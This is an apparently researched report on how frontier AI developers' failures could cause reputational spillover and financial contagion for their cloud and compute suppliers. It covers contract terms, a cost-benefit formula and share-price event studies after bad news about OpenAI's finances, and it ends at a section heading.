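# Reputational and financial risk to cloud providers that serve frontier AI developers

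## What cloud and compute providers supply to AI developers

Cloud and compute providers rent chips, data centres and networks to other organisations, including frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general AI models. The best-known developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), depend on capacity that other companies own. Their largest suppliers include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also sell office software, retail goods and advertising to people who may never use a chatbot.

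This arrangement exposes a supplier to its customer's mistakes. If an AI model causes a disaster, the company that hosted it may lose trust or business even though it did nothing wrong (reputational spillover). If a developer runs out of money, the loss can pass to its supplier through unpaid contracts, debt, shareholdings or investors' expectations (financial contagion). A supplier that feared either outcome enough might police its customers even if no law required it to. Whether suppliers do this is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what they sell and on what terms.

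### Why a developer rents

A frontier model needs tens of thousands of AI accelerators, chips specialised for this kind of computing, both during training and when customers use it. Developers tend to rent this computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the large upfront cost of data centres and to economies of scale.

In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts in its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. From January to June 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Less than a third of the computing bill went on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which is based on the same filing. Most of the rest went on training,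 research and the company's own use of Claude. So a developer pays for a lot of capacity well before that capacity earns anything, and would rather not build the data centres as well.

The supplier gets a very large customer on a long contract. It may also get a buyer for chips it designed itself, such as Amazon's Trainium or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which compete with Nvidia's. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Memphis, told investors that renting to Anthropic was a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", as quoted in The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

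### Renting, reselling and owning

People tend to speak of a "partnership" between a cloud company and an AI developer, which hides three quite different relations.

Renting out capacity is the simplest arrangement. The supplier's main worry is that the customer will stop paying and leave it with data centers full of expensive chips. The public is hardly aware of the link between the two companies, since someone who uses Claude has little reason to know who owns the data center it runs in.

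Reselling seems the most likely source of reputational spillover because it puts the supplier's name on the product. A business can buy Claude through its existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, and the cloud company sends the bill, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Such sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first six months of 2026, according to a Hindustan Times report on the filing. If the model leaks a bank's data or wrecks its systems, the bank will probably call the cloud company first, because that is the company it has a contract with.

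A supplier that owns shares in a developer gains or loses money as the developer's value changes, even if nobody blames the supplier for anything. Amazon's agreements cap its holding in Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although either investor can waive its cap, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.27 trillion at the close of its first day on the Nasdaq exchange, 19 November 2026, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). A 12% holding would be worth roughly $150 billion, more than the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon may well hold less than 12% after the offering, but its shareholding could plausibly matter more to it than its cloud revenue from Anthropic.

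In practice the same company often does all three, and lends money besides. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, built a map of about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They draw an arrow from each supplier to the organisation it supplies, and point out that where the arrows form a loop, nobody is clearly "upstream" any more. Amazon and Anthropic form such a loop. Amazon provides chips and capital, Anthropic provides models that Amazon uses and sells, and trouble at either company can reach the other. (The map rests on public documents, so it misses private deals.)

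### Who supplies whom

Microsoft and OpenAI have the oldest of the big relationships. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for some years. The companies dropped that exclusivity in stages. Under the revision that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April 2026, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, now up to a fixed total. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner and a major shareholder, so the revision loosened the reselling tie much more than the cloud supply and investment ties. Particle News, a news aggregator, puts Microsoft's stake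 at nearly 27% and OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft's Azure cloud at $250 billion, but neither figure appears in Microsoft's announcement.

In February 2026, Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. In the same deal, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. AWS also became the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses run teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Distributing Frontier is riskier for AWS's reputation than distributing a chatbot, because agents that act inside a customer's systems can do more damage there.

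Anthropic has spread its purchases more widely. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft from the version of the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 2 November. These minimums make up a little under a third of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, which had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November and were nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan that accounts for part of the remainder, under which Anthropic would lease data centres more directly and depend less on companies that compete with it.

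SpaceX supplies compute and also contains a frontier developer, xAI, which makes the Grok models. In May 2026 it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site while renting capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic, a direct rival, according to SpaceX's S-1, as quoted in Willison (2026). xAI and its supplier are part of the same company, so xAI does not have to rent these chips from an outside provider. The same is true of Google and its Gemini models.

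All the suppliers described so far are diversified providers, with large businesses besides AI hosting. Oracle, which rents capacity to OpenAI, is also diversified, since it sells databases and business software. Specialised providers, which the press calls neoclouds, earn most of their revenue from AI computing. CoreWeave, which also supplies OpenAI, is the best known. Nscale is a newer one, and Anthropic has agreed to pay it roughly $45 billion over six years for capacity at a planned campus in West Virginia, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions*. A specialised provider has little other business that a scandal could damage, but losing one customer could bankrupt it.

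| Supplier and developer | Capacity | Resale | Ownership | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $250 billion (press figure) | Non-exclusive since April 2026 | Major shareholder, nearly 27% (press figure) | Microsoft; Particle News |
| Amazon, OpenAI | $38 billion, plus $100 billion over 8 years | Sole outside distributor of OpenAI Frontier | $50 billion announced, $35 billion of it conditional | Amazon |
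| Google, Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes | About $23 billion invested, $20 billion more conditional | Sean; Hindustan Times |
| Amazon, Anthropic | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes | About $18 billion invested, up to $15 billion more conditional | Sean; Hindustan Times |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Yes | Shareholder | Sean; Zinner |
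| SpaceX, Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | None reported | None reported | Zinner |
| Nscale, Anthropic | About $45 billion over 6 years | None reported | None reported | Vested Finance |

### Who bears the risk under the contracts

An ordinary cloud customer accepts the provider's standard contract, which usually includes four clauses that protect the provider if the customer misbehaves. The acceptable use policy lists prohibited uses, such as breaking into other people's computers. The right to suspend lets the provider cut off a customer who breaks that policy, endangers other users or stops paying. The cap on liability limits what the customer can recover from the provider, often to the previous twelve months' fees. The customer indemnity requires the customer to cover the provider's losses if a third party sues over something the customer did.

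These clauses shift legal costs towards the customer and let the provider cut off service, but the provider still faces risk. A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract, so an injured third party can still sue the provider where the law allows. An indemnity is worth only what the customer can pay, and an accident big enough to trigger a serious claim on a developer might also bankrupt it. None of the four clauses compensates the provider for losing other customers, such as hospitals and banks.

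A developer that spends $100 billion presumably negotiates its own terms, so the standard form is only a rough guide. What Anthropic has disclosed mostly concerns payment and exit. It owes its minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", and Zinner reports that it can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to put things right. (It can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal for capacity that Microsoft never delivers.)

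Whether a provider can suspend a developer over safety concerns without risking large losses may depend on the wording of one contract clause. If Amazon suspended Anthropic under a contract that allowed suspension on those grounds, Anthropic might well still owe its minimum payments, and the suspension would cost Amazon little. If the contract did not allow it, Amazon could itself be in breach and would risk giving Anthropic a way out of a $110 billion commitment.

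According to Zinner, either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If SpaceX wanted to distance itself from Anthropic, it could do so without alleging wrongdoing. It would only need to find another tenant for the chips or use them itself.

### What a provider can see

A 2024 analysis by Heim and colleagues finds that providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. A provider could probably use these to tell whether a large job is training a model or serving one, and how much computing it has used. It cannot check what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless it has direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will one day let customers prove such things without revealing their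 secrets, and want the law to give providers a checking role. Their analysis covers rented hardware but not services that offer ready-made models, which is where the reselling happens.

Providers see more of the commercial side. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its operations and computing needs, and that they can see its prices and terms. A cloud company may therefore have a good idea of how fast Claude is selling but little idea of whether the next model is dangerous. I expect such suppliers to respond much more to public incidents than to risks that only the developer knows about.

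### The claim and what would count against it

The claim at issue is that diversified providers refuse, delay, limit or attach safety conditions to their service for frontier developers because they fear that a developer's failure would damage their other business. The motive is much harder to establish than the action. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the capacity it rents from others was arriving late, so a provider can delay service to a customer simply because it lacks capacity. Anthropic also warns that its suppliers, as competitors, could "prioritize their own compute needs". A cloud company that restricts a rival's model may cite caution when its actual motive is competitive.

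The claim would be well supported if a provider turned down revenue and documents or testimony showed that it did so to avoid harm to its wider business. The claim would be weaker if providers learned of serious failures and kept adding capacity, investing and reselling on the same terms. It would also be weaker if specialised providers, which have little other business to protect, were just as cautious as Microsoft or Amazon, because fear of unpaid bills would then explain the caution equally well.

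## How a developer's failure could cost its supplier

When a frontier AI developer fails, its compute provider can lose money in five ways. Customers or staff may blame the provider. A large customer may threaten to take its other business away. Regulators or courts may pursue the provider, the developer may stop paying its bills, and any shares the provider holds in the developer may lose value. A provider can worry about one of these risks and hardly care about the rest, and only some of them give it a reason to care whether the developer's models are safe.

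### Customers or staff blame the supplier

A cloud company loses sales or staff over a developer's failure only if several things happen. People must hear about the failure, know that the cloud company hosts the developer, sells its products or owns part of it, and decide that the failure reflects badly on the cloud company. Enough of them must then act despite the difficulty, for example by moving their data to another cloud or, if they are engineers at the company, by quitting. For customers, acting is probably the hardest step, because moving a large organisation's systems between clouds is slow and expensive.

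In *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, Wang and Laufer (2025) theorize that people blame a company for another company's crisis when they easily connect the two companies (*accessibility*) and take the crisis as a sign of a wider problem that both share (*diagnosticity*). They list five kinds of AI crisis that people tend to see as signs of a wider problem: deceptive content, job losses, technical failures, leaks of private data, and discrimination. They also cite research in which people saw AI systems as very similar, which would make any AI crisis more likely to spread to other companies.

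The theory is about companies of the same kind, such as two newspapers or two charities, and gives mixed results when applied to a supplier and its customer. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon can easily connect Amazon with Anthropic, while someone chatting with Claude on a phone probably cannot. The type of failure also matters. People learn nothing about whether a data centre works when a chatbot running in it gives a teenager dangerous advice, but if hackers get into a developer's systems through its cloud account, every other customer of that cloud has reason to worry. On this theory, a provider should suffer most from security failures in models that it resells, and least from offensive output by the models of a developer that only rents its chips.

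Wang and Laufer cite only press stories in which concern spread, so their evidence cannot show how often it doesn't. Some of that evidence is also unreliable. They say that the share prices of Waymo and Zoox fell after a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, seriously injured a pedestrian. But Waymo belongs to Alphabet and Zoox to Amazon, and neither has a share price of its own.

Wang and Laufer's closest example to a commercial tie involves Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had collected billions of photos from the web. After a privacy breach at Clearview in 2020, Bank of America publicly denied that it had ever been a client. The bank evidently thought that a business relationship alone could hurt it. But it was worried about being seen as a customer of the disgraced company, whereas a cloud provider would be a supplier. The bank could also truthfully deny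 the link, which is roughly what Wang and Laufer advise companies to do. Amazon could not deny a link to Anthropic, because it rents chips to Anthropic, resells Claude and owns Anthropic shares.

The harm to a provider may depend as much on what people blame it for as on whether they blame it. *Capability reputation, character reputation, and exchange partners' reactions to adverse events* (Park and Rogan, 2019) distinguishes a company's reputation for capability from its reputation for character. A hospital may dislike Microsoft's choice of customers and still trust Microsoft to keep its patient records online. I would expect such a hospital to complain but remain a customer.

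A company's reputation suffers more when it looks careless than when it looks unlucky. Minor and Morgan's *CSR as reputation insurance* argues that the toy maker Mattel, which had trouble with its Chinese suppliers, would suffer serious and lasting damage if the public thought it had neglected to oversee them, but much less if the public saw an honest mistake. In this case a buyer takes the blame for its suppliers, but the same reasoning probably applies to a supplier blamed for its customer. If so, a cloud provider that inspects a developer's models, finds something dangerous and keeps serving the developer will look negligent, while one that never inspected them can say it did not know. Fear of blame could therefore lead some providers to check their customers less.

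### Firms that share a reputation

In 2002 King, Lenox and Barnett argued that companies in the same industry share a "reputation commons". When outsiders cannot judge each company separately, one company's accident lowers their opinion of all the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) summarises this argument and cites an earlier study, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall. Outsiders can also punish a whole industry because they cannot tell who is guilty. For example, the US government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up certain toxic waste dumps because it could not work out which companies had filled them.

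Barnett and King tested the idea on the US chemical industry. They studied 735 companies with chemical operations, including diversified ones, and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. For each accident, they measured other companies' abnormal returns over five days, meaning the share price movement that the wider market does not explain. Spillover to other companies grew after 1984, when gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed at least 3,000 people. It shrank after the industry launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety codes and public outreach, in the late 1980s.

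The companies that had the accidents lost only about 1% of their value on average, and larger companies lost much less. If AI accidents are similar, a routine incident at a developer would have little effect on the value of a cloud provider the size of Microsoft. But the Bhopal disaster made investors react more strongly to later, smaller accidents at other companies. An AI disaster on that scale could have the same effect, and providers might then worry about incidents they would previously have ignored.

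Responsible Care seems to have reduced the spillover, even though earlier studies that Barnett and King cite found that its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. Companies can protect a shared reputation by reassuring people, without becoming safer. Cloud providers that feared spillover might well do the same by publishing joint principles while continuing to serve every developer.

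The theory may not apply to suppliers at all, because chemical companies make similar things in similar plants, whereas renting out chips and training a model are quite different jobs. The comparison works best for Google, which supplies Anthropic and also develops frontier models itself. A disaster at Anthropic could make people distrust Gemini, and Google could not prevent that by dropping Anthropic as a customer. Reputations may also be sturdier than this literature suggests. In *my publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Barnett describes a 2018 experiment on media rankings that led him and a co-author to conclude that reputations are less fragile than people often claim.

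The public sometimes blames the wrong company. According to Barnett and King, campaigners against bad working conditions targeted Starbucks and Nike even though conditions at the two companies' suppliers were no worse than at their rivals' suppliers. Cloud companies can be wrongly blamed too, as when early accounts attributed the outages of 3 September 2026 to a shared cloud.

### A large customer threatens to leave

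A government or other large buyer that objects to a developer can put pressure on the developer's cloud provider, even without an accident or public outrage. If the buyer already purchases many other services from the provider, it can tell the provider to choose between the two customers. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk raised this possibility for Anthropic's suppliers.

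A customer's threat to cancel its contracts over a developer is much easier for a provider to act on than a vague worry about public opinion. The provider knows who is threatening it, what contracts it would lose, and what it has to do to keep them. If it gives in, that shows it fears losing the customer, but it isn't evidence that it fears AI accidents, because the customer's objection may have nothing to do with safety. A government could even object to a developer for being too cautious.

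### Regulators or courts pursue the supplier

If an AI model caused a serious accident and the developer could not pay for all the damage, the victims' lawyers would look for someone else to sue. A cloud company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue would be an obvious candidate. Their case would probably be stronger if the company had sold the model itself, or had known about the danger and done nothing. Even if the company won, it would have to pay its own lawyers and might have to hand over embarrassing internal emails.

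Fines can be larger for a diversified provider than for a small one that does the same thing. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for prohibited AI practices, so a company's retail or software revenue raises the maximum. A provider that only rents out chips would probably fall outside this rule, but one that puts its own name on an AI system might be covered.

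A provider can also get into trouble over what it tells investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites settlements that the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reached with Facebook, the education company Pearson and Altaba, formerly Yahoo. The SEC had accused all three of presenting a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 over the misuse of its users' data. A cloud company that knew of a serious incident at a developer but told investors only that one "may" occur could face a similar charge, though a penalty of that size would be trivial for Microsoft or Amazon.

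### The developer cannot pay

A provider that signs a large contract with a developer often borrows to build the data centre and counts on the developer's payments to repay the loan. If its revenue falls short, the developer may miss payments or insist on a lower price, but the provider still owes its lenders. The provider can look for another tenant, but if the developer was one of the largest buyers of computing power, its collapse would push down the price that everyone else pays. Meanwhile, the provider's chips lose value as newer ones come out.

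Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its present revenue could cover, so its suppliers are relying on that revenue growing very rapidly. Their counterparty exposure, the amount they would lose if Anthropic did not pay, is smaller than the total commitment because they could save some running costs and rent some of the chips to other customers.

After a safety failure, a government might order a developer to withdraw its main model, or customers might abandon it, and a few months later the developer could be unable to pay its cloud provider. So even a specialised provider that the public has never heard of has some reason to care about accidents. But a developer seems more likely to run out of money because a rival undercut its prices or investors lost patience. To protect itself against unpaid bills, a provider would ask for deposits, guarantees or shorter contracts, none of which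 makes a model safer.

### The supplier's stake loses value

If Amazon holds the full 12% of Anthropic that its agreements normally allow, a 20% fall from the first-day share price would cost it about $30 billion on paper, perhaps within a day or two.

Amazon could not avoid that loss by refusing to serve Anthropic, because cutting off a developer during a crisis would probably push the developer's shares down further. Owning a stake gives the provider a reason to want safe models, and perhaps to press for them in private, but also a reason to keep a troubled developer running and to say little in public about its problems.

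### A rule for deciding whether to serve

A simple formula shows how these losses add up. It is only an illustration with made-up figures, and real providers may decide quite differently. Suppose a provider agrees to serve a developer if

G > p(sB + D + L)

- G is what the provider gains from serving the developer before any failure.
- p is the chance of a failure that people connect with the provider.
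- s is the share of its other business that the provider would then lose.
- B is the value of that other business.
- D is the cost of unpaid contracts and of data centres that nobody wants to rent.
- L is the legal cost.

The right-hand side is the expected loss. Dividing G by the sum in brackets gives the highest chance of failure at which serving the developer still pays. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

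| Provider | G | B | s | D | L | Loss if the failure happens | Highest p at which it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified, few customers leave | 20 | 2,000 | 1% | 10 | 5 | 35 | 57% |
| Diversified, many customers leave | 20 | 2,000 | 10% | 10 | 5 | 215 | 9% |
| Specialised | 5 | 20 | 10% | 40 | 1 | 43 | 12% |

The diversified provider's decision depends almost entirely on s, the share of its other business it expects to lose if the developer fails. At 1% it would serve a developer that is more likely than not to fail, but at 10% it would accept only a 9% risk of failure. The specialised provider's decision hardly depends on s. It would accept a risk of only about 12% even if s were zero, but 22% if D fell from 40 to 20. Two providers can therefore appear about equally cautious when one is limited by s and the other by D.

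I think the more surprising result is how rarely a provider would refuse to serve a developer. If the diversified provider puts the chance of a failure at 2%, it would turn the developer away only if it expected a failure to destroy about half of its other business. But leaving D and L aside, a credible government threat to just over 1% of that business would outweigh the $20 billion gain, because the loss would be nearly certain.

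Providers that fear spillover are more likely to impose safety conditions on developers than to refuse to serve them. When s is 10%, cutting the chance of failure by one percentage point is worth $2.15 billion to the diversified provider. The same cut would be worth only $0.35 billion if s were 1%, and $0.43 billion to the specialised provider. A diversified provider that took s = 10% seriously should be willing to spend a lot on checking its customers while continuing to serve them.

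It becomes harder to walk away once the data centre exists. If cutting off the developer would leave the building empty, the provider loses D for certain and gives up G as well, so it keeps serving as long as G + D > p(sB + D + L). With the table's figures, the specialised provider would then carry on even if it knew that the developer was going to fail. The diversified provider with s at 10% would tolerate 14% instead of 9%. (A contract that let the provider suspend service and still collect its minimum payments would change this a lot.)

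The formula also combines very different kinds of failure. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a scandal that triggers all the losses, and a separate 10% chance that the developer goes bankrupt without a scandal, which costs only D. The specialised provider's expected loss is then $4.86 billion, more than four-fifths of it from the bankruptcy without a scandal. The diversified provider with s at 10% expects to lose $5.3 billion, about four-fifths of it from the scandal. The specialised provider therefore has reason to concentrate on the developer's accounts, while the diversified provider has reason to spend more of its time on the developer's safety record.

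All of this depends on a guess about s, which none of the studies described here measures for a cloud provider. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $200 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $2 billion, and many executives would disagree. It leaves out the provider's shares in the developer because the provider would own those whether or not it served the developer.

### When every rival serves the same developer

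Customers can punish a cloud provider for a developer's failure only if they have a better provider to move to. A hospital that was angry with Amazon about Claude could move to Google or Microsoft, but both also sell Claude. The hospital would pay for a difficult migration and still be using one of Anthropic's suppliers. Most customers in that position would stay, so a provider would lose fewer customers when more of its competitors serve the same developer.

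OpenAI's suppliers have moved the same way. While Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, a customer who wanted to avoid OpenAI could choose Amazon. Amazon now hosts OpenAI and distributes one of its products. If that change lowered s from 10% to 1%, the diversified provider in the table would tolerate a 57% chance of failure instead of 9%, even though the developer would be no safer.

After a bad enough disaster, companies might move systems back into their own buildings, or governments might impose expensive rules on every cloud provider. One provider could not prevent this by refusing to serve the developer, because the developer would rent from another. This is a commons problem, since all the providers might be better off if they all refused, but each loses money by refusing alone. An agreement to refuse together could break antitrust law, which Barnett and King note often stops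 industry bodies from controlling what their members do.

If one large provider did refuse to serve the developer, s would rise a little for all the others, because their unhappy customers could switch to it. The provider that refused would have to give up the developer's money in the hope of winning those customers later.

### What providers tell investors

If cloud companies saw their AI customers as a serious risk, they would probably say so in their annual reports, because US law requires listed companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. More than 70% of companies in the S&P 500 index of large US companies now name AI as a risk, up from 12% two years earlier, according to National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025). The most common worry, cited by 38%, is reputation. Eighteen companies warned of the reverse risk, that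 a failure at a cloud provider or other technology vendor could hurt them. The National Law Review cautions, though, that lawyers write these passages defensively and look at what other companies have written.

Microsoft described a similar risk in August 2018, a year before it first invested in OpenAI. In an annual report reproduced by Allmendinger and colleagues, it warned of damage to its brand "if we enable or offer AI solutions that are controversial". "Enable" is broad enough to cover what customers build on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also warned that bad data practices "by Microsoft or others" could make people less willing to accept AI, which is effectively reputational spillover. The passage does not name any customer or indicate how likely or how large the damage might be.

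Alphabet warned investors more vaguely that its own AI efforts might bring risks such as harmful content and inaccuracies. Amazon has disclosed very little. Of 150 incidents involving its AI systems, only 8 were of a kind that its filings had already warned about. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company of that size. That would fit a diversified provider whose s is close to zero for ordinary incidents.

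These figures come from a much larger comparison of AI incidents with what companies had told investors. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used Claude models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples against a human coder, who mostly agreed. They could then compare 1,901 incidents with filings the company had made before and after each one.

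In half of these cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk. In 44.5% it disclosed the risk both before and after the incident, and in 5% it disclosed the risk only afterwards. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as security flaws and wrong answers, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers think this is because few people can sue over disinformation or otherwise make the company pay for it. However, they did not measure costs, so they cannot rule out that companies incurred costs they did not disclose.

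Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type a company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies do not seem to be learning from their own incidents. Of 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk, only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at that company. More than a quarter of the 972 came in the first three months of 2024, when most companies were writing their first full annual reports since the release of ChatGPT. A new warning about an AI risk is therefore weak evidence that a company has become more concerned about that risk.

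The study also provides almost no evidence about hosting. Allmendinger and colleagues link each incident to the company that provided or deployed the AI system, rather than the company whose data centre it ran in. They had to leave out developers not listed on a US stock exchange, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. If ChatGPT harmed someone while running on Microsoft's or Oracle's chips, the study would not count the incident against either company for hosting it. The researchers have published their data, so someone could match OpenAI's incidents to the filings of the companies that host it.

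## Suppliers' share prices after bad news about OpenAI's finances

Share prices show within hours how much investors expect a developer's troubles to cost its suppliers. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which both rent computing power to OpenAI, fell much further than the market on 28 April, 8 October and 4 December 2026, when investors were reacting to disappointing figures about OpenAI's revenue. Both also fell steeply on 14 October, when investors were alarmed by CoreWeave's debt. The news on these days was about money rather than AI accidents, so the falls are evidence of financial contagion, not reputational spillover.

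### How an event study works

A supplier's shares may fall on the day its customer has bad news only because most shares fell that day. Economists use an event study to separate the effect of the news from that of the market. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, use that to predict its return on the day of the news, and subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

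The prediction usually comes from a market model:

Expected return = α + β × market return

- α (alpha) is the return the share tends to have on a day when the market does not move. It is usually close to zero.
- β (beta) is how strongly the share responds to the market. A share with a β of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%.

Suppose a share with an α of zero and a β of 1.5 falls 6% on a day when the market falls 2%. The model predicts a fall of 3%, so the abnormal return is −3%. If the abnormal return is +1% the next day, the two-day sum, called the cumulative abnormal return, is −2%. Researchers add up several days because news can leak early and investors can react late. A longer window includes more of the reaction, but also more unrelated news.

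### Suppliers in other industries

Car recalls are a useful comparison because a carmaker's mistake can reduce orders for suppliers that did nothing wrong. *Product Recall Contagion in the Supply Chain* (Pupovac, Astvansh and colleagues, 2025) covers 27 recalls between 2010 and 2016, each affecting at least a million vehicles. It matches the 11 carmakers involved with 46 listed suppliers, giving 896 supplier-recall pairs. It excludes recalls caused by a supplier's own faulty parts, since shareholders would have had reason to blame the supplier directly.

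Each supplier's α and β were estimated from about 240 trading days that ended shortly before the recall. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was −0.40%. For a supplier worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $40 million.

Suppliers that depended more on the carmaker for revenue lost more. Only 223 of the 896 pairs had the revenue figures needed to test this, because many companies do not disclose how much each customer buys. Suppliers that had voluntarily published information about their customers did better than the others by roughly 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points over three days. Pupovac and colleagues think shareholders fear the worst when they cannot tell how much business is at risk.

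Bigger recalls and heavier press coverage also made share prices fall further. Reports that the defect had injured or killed people made no statistically reliable difference, though the estimated effect was negative, so the study does not rule out an effect. The result still fits the idea that a supplier's shareholders care mainly about lost orders, and about harm to the public only if it reduces orders. If cloud investors think the same way, a dangerous model that keeps selling well would hardly affect a provider's share price.

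Bad news about a customer does not always lower its suppliers' share prices. When a critical research report caused one multinational conglomerate's shares to fall sharply, its direct suppliers and customers were largely unaffected, probably because they had little exposure to it. Suppliers' shares also often begin to move before the news about their customer is public, so measuring the change over a single day can miss part of the reaction.

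### When the news moves the whole market

An event study assumes that the market index shows what would have happened without the news. This is reasonable for a recall at one carmaker, but much less so for news about OpenAI. In *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) warn that news about one AI company can move the index that researchers use as a benchmark. All three work at the Brattle Group, a consultancy that provides economic evidence for lawsuits.

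Comparing a company's shares with an index that includes its rivals can make the effect of news look too large or too small. In July 2020 Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips, and shares in its rival AMD rose. That rise would have lifted an index containing AMD and made Intel's abnormal loss look too large. When Biogen won approval for an Alzheimer's drug in 2021, shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar one, also rose. Subtracting the return of an index that included Eli Lilly would have hidden part of Biogen's gain.

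Bad news about OpenAI's revenue seems to work more like the Biogen case. It lowers the share prices of Nvidia and other chip companies, which make up a large part of the Nasdaq indexes. Subtracting the Nasdaq's fall from Oracle's therefore removes some of the damage the news caused and understates Oracle's loss. Johannesson and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with different indexes, leaving out companies that the news affects, and looking at price movements within the day.

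The calculations below are cruder than a proper event study. They subtract the market's return from the share's, which sets α to zero and β to 1. Shares in indebted AI companies probably have a β above 1, which would make the true abnormal losses smaller.

### 28 April 2026: missed targets

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and new users. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told colleagues that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough, according to Global News' *AI stocks tumble following report over OpenAI’s growth targets*. Her warning was more worrying for suppliers than the missed targets, since she would have to find the money to pay them.

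Oracle closed down 4% and CoreWeave 5.8%, while the Nasdaq composite index fell 0.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Worries Have Returned to Wall Street. Now Come Earnings*. The market-adjusted falls are

- Oracle: −4.0 − (−0.9) = −3.1 percentage points
- CoreWeave: −5.8 − (−0.9) = −4.9 percentage points.

If CoreWeave's β were 2, the market's decline would account for 1.8 percentage points of its 5.8% fall, leaving 4.0 points that the market doesn't explain. Before trading opened, Oracle had been down almost 7% and CoreWeave 7.4%, so some investors evidently thought the first reaction was overdone.

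Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that has committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI, fell over 9% in Tokyo. Subtracting the Nasdaq's change from that fall would mean little, because the Nasdaq is the wrong benchmark for a Japanese share. SoftBank finances OpenAI rather than renting it chips, so the large fall suggests that owning part of a developer can be at least as risky as supplying it.

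Microsoft's shares rose about 1%, or 1.9 percentage points more than the Nasdaq. Hindustan Times counts Microsoft among the companies with "less direct ties" to OpenAI, although it is a major shareholder in OpenAI and its primary cloud partner. Other news may explain the rise. The day before, Microsoft had announced a revised agreement with OpenAI that ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were also due to publish quarterly results the day after the rise, so investors may have been buying for reasons unrelated to OpenAI.

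The losses were concentrated in companies that supply or finance OpenAI, as one would expect if the report caused them. The Dow Jones index fell less than 0.1%, and software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce rose. Oil prices were also at their highest since the ceasefire between the US and Iran, but they explain this pattern poorly.

### 8 October: a lower revenue figure

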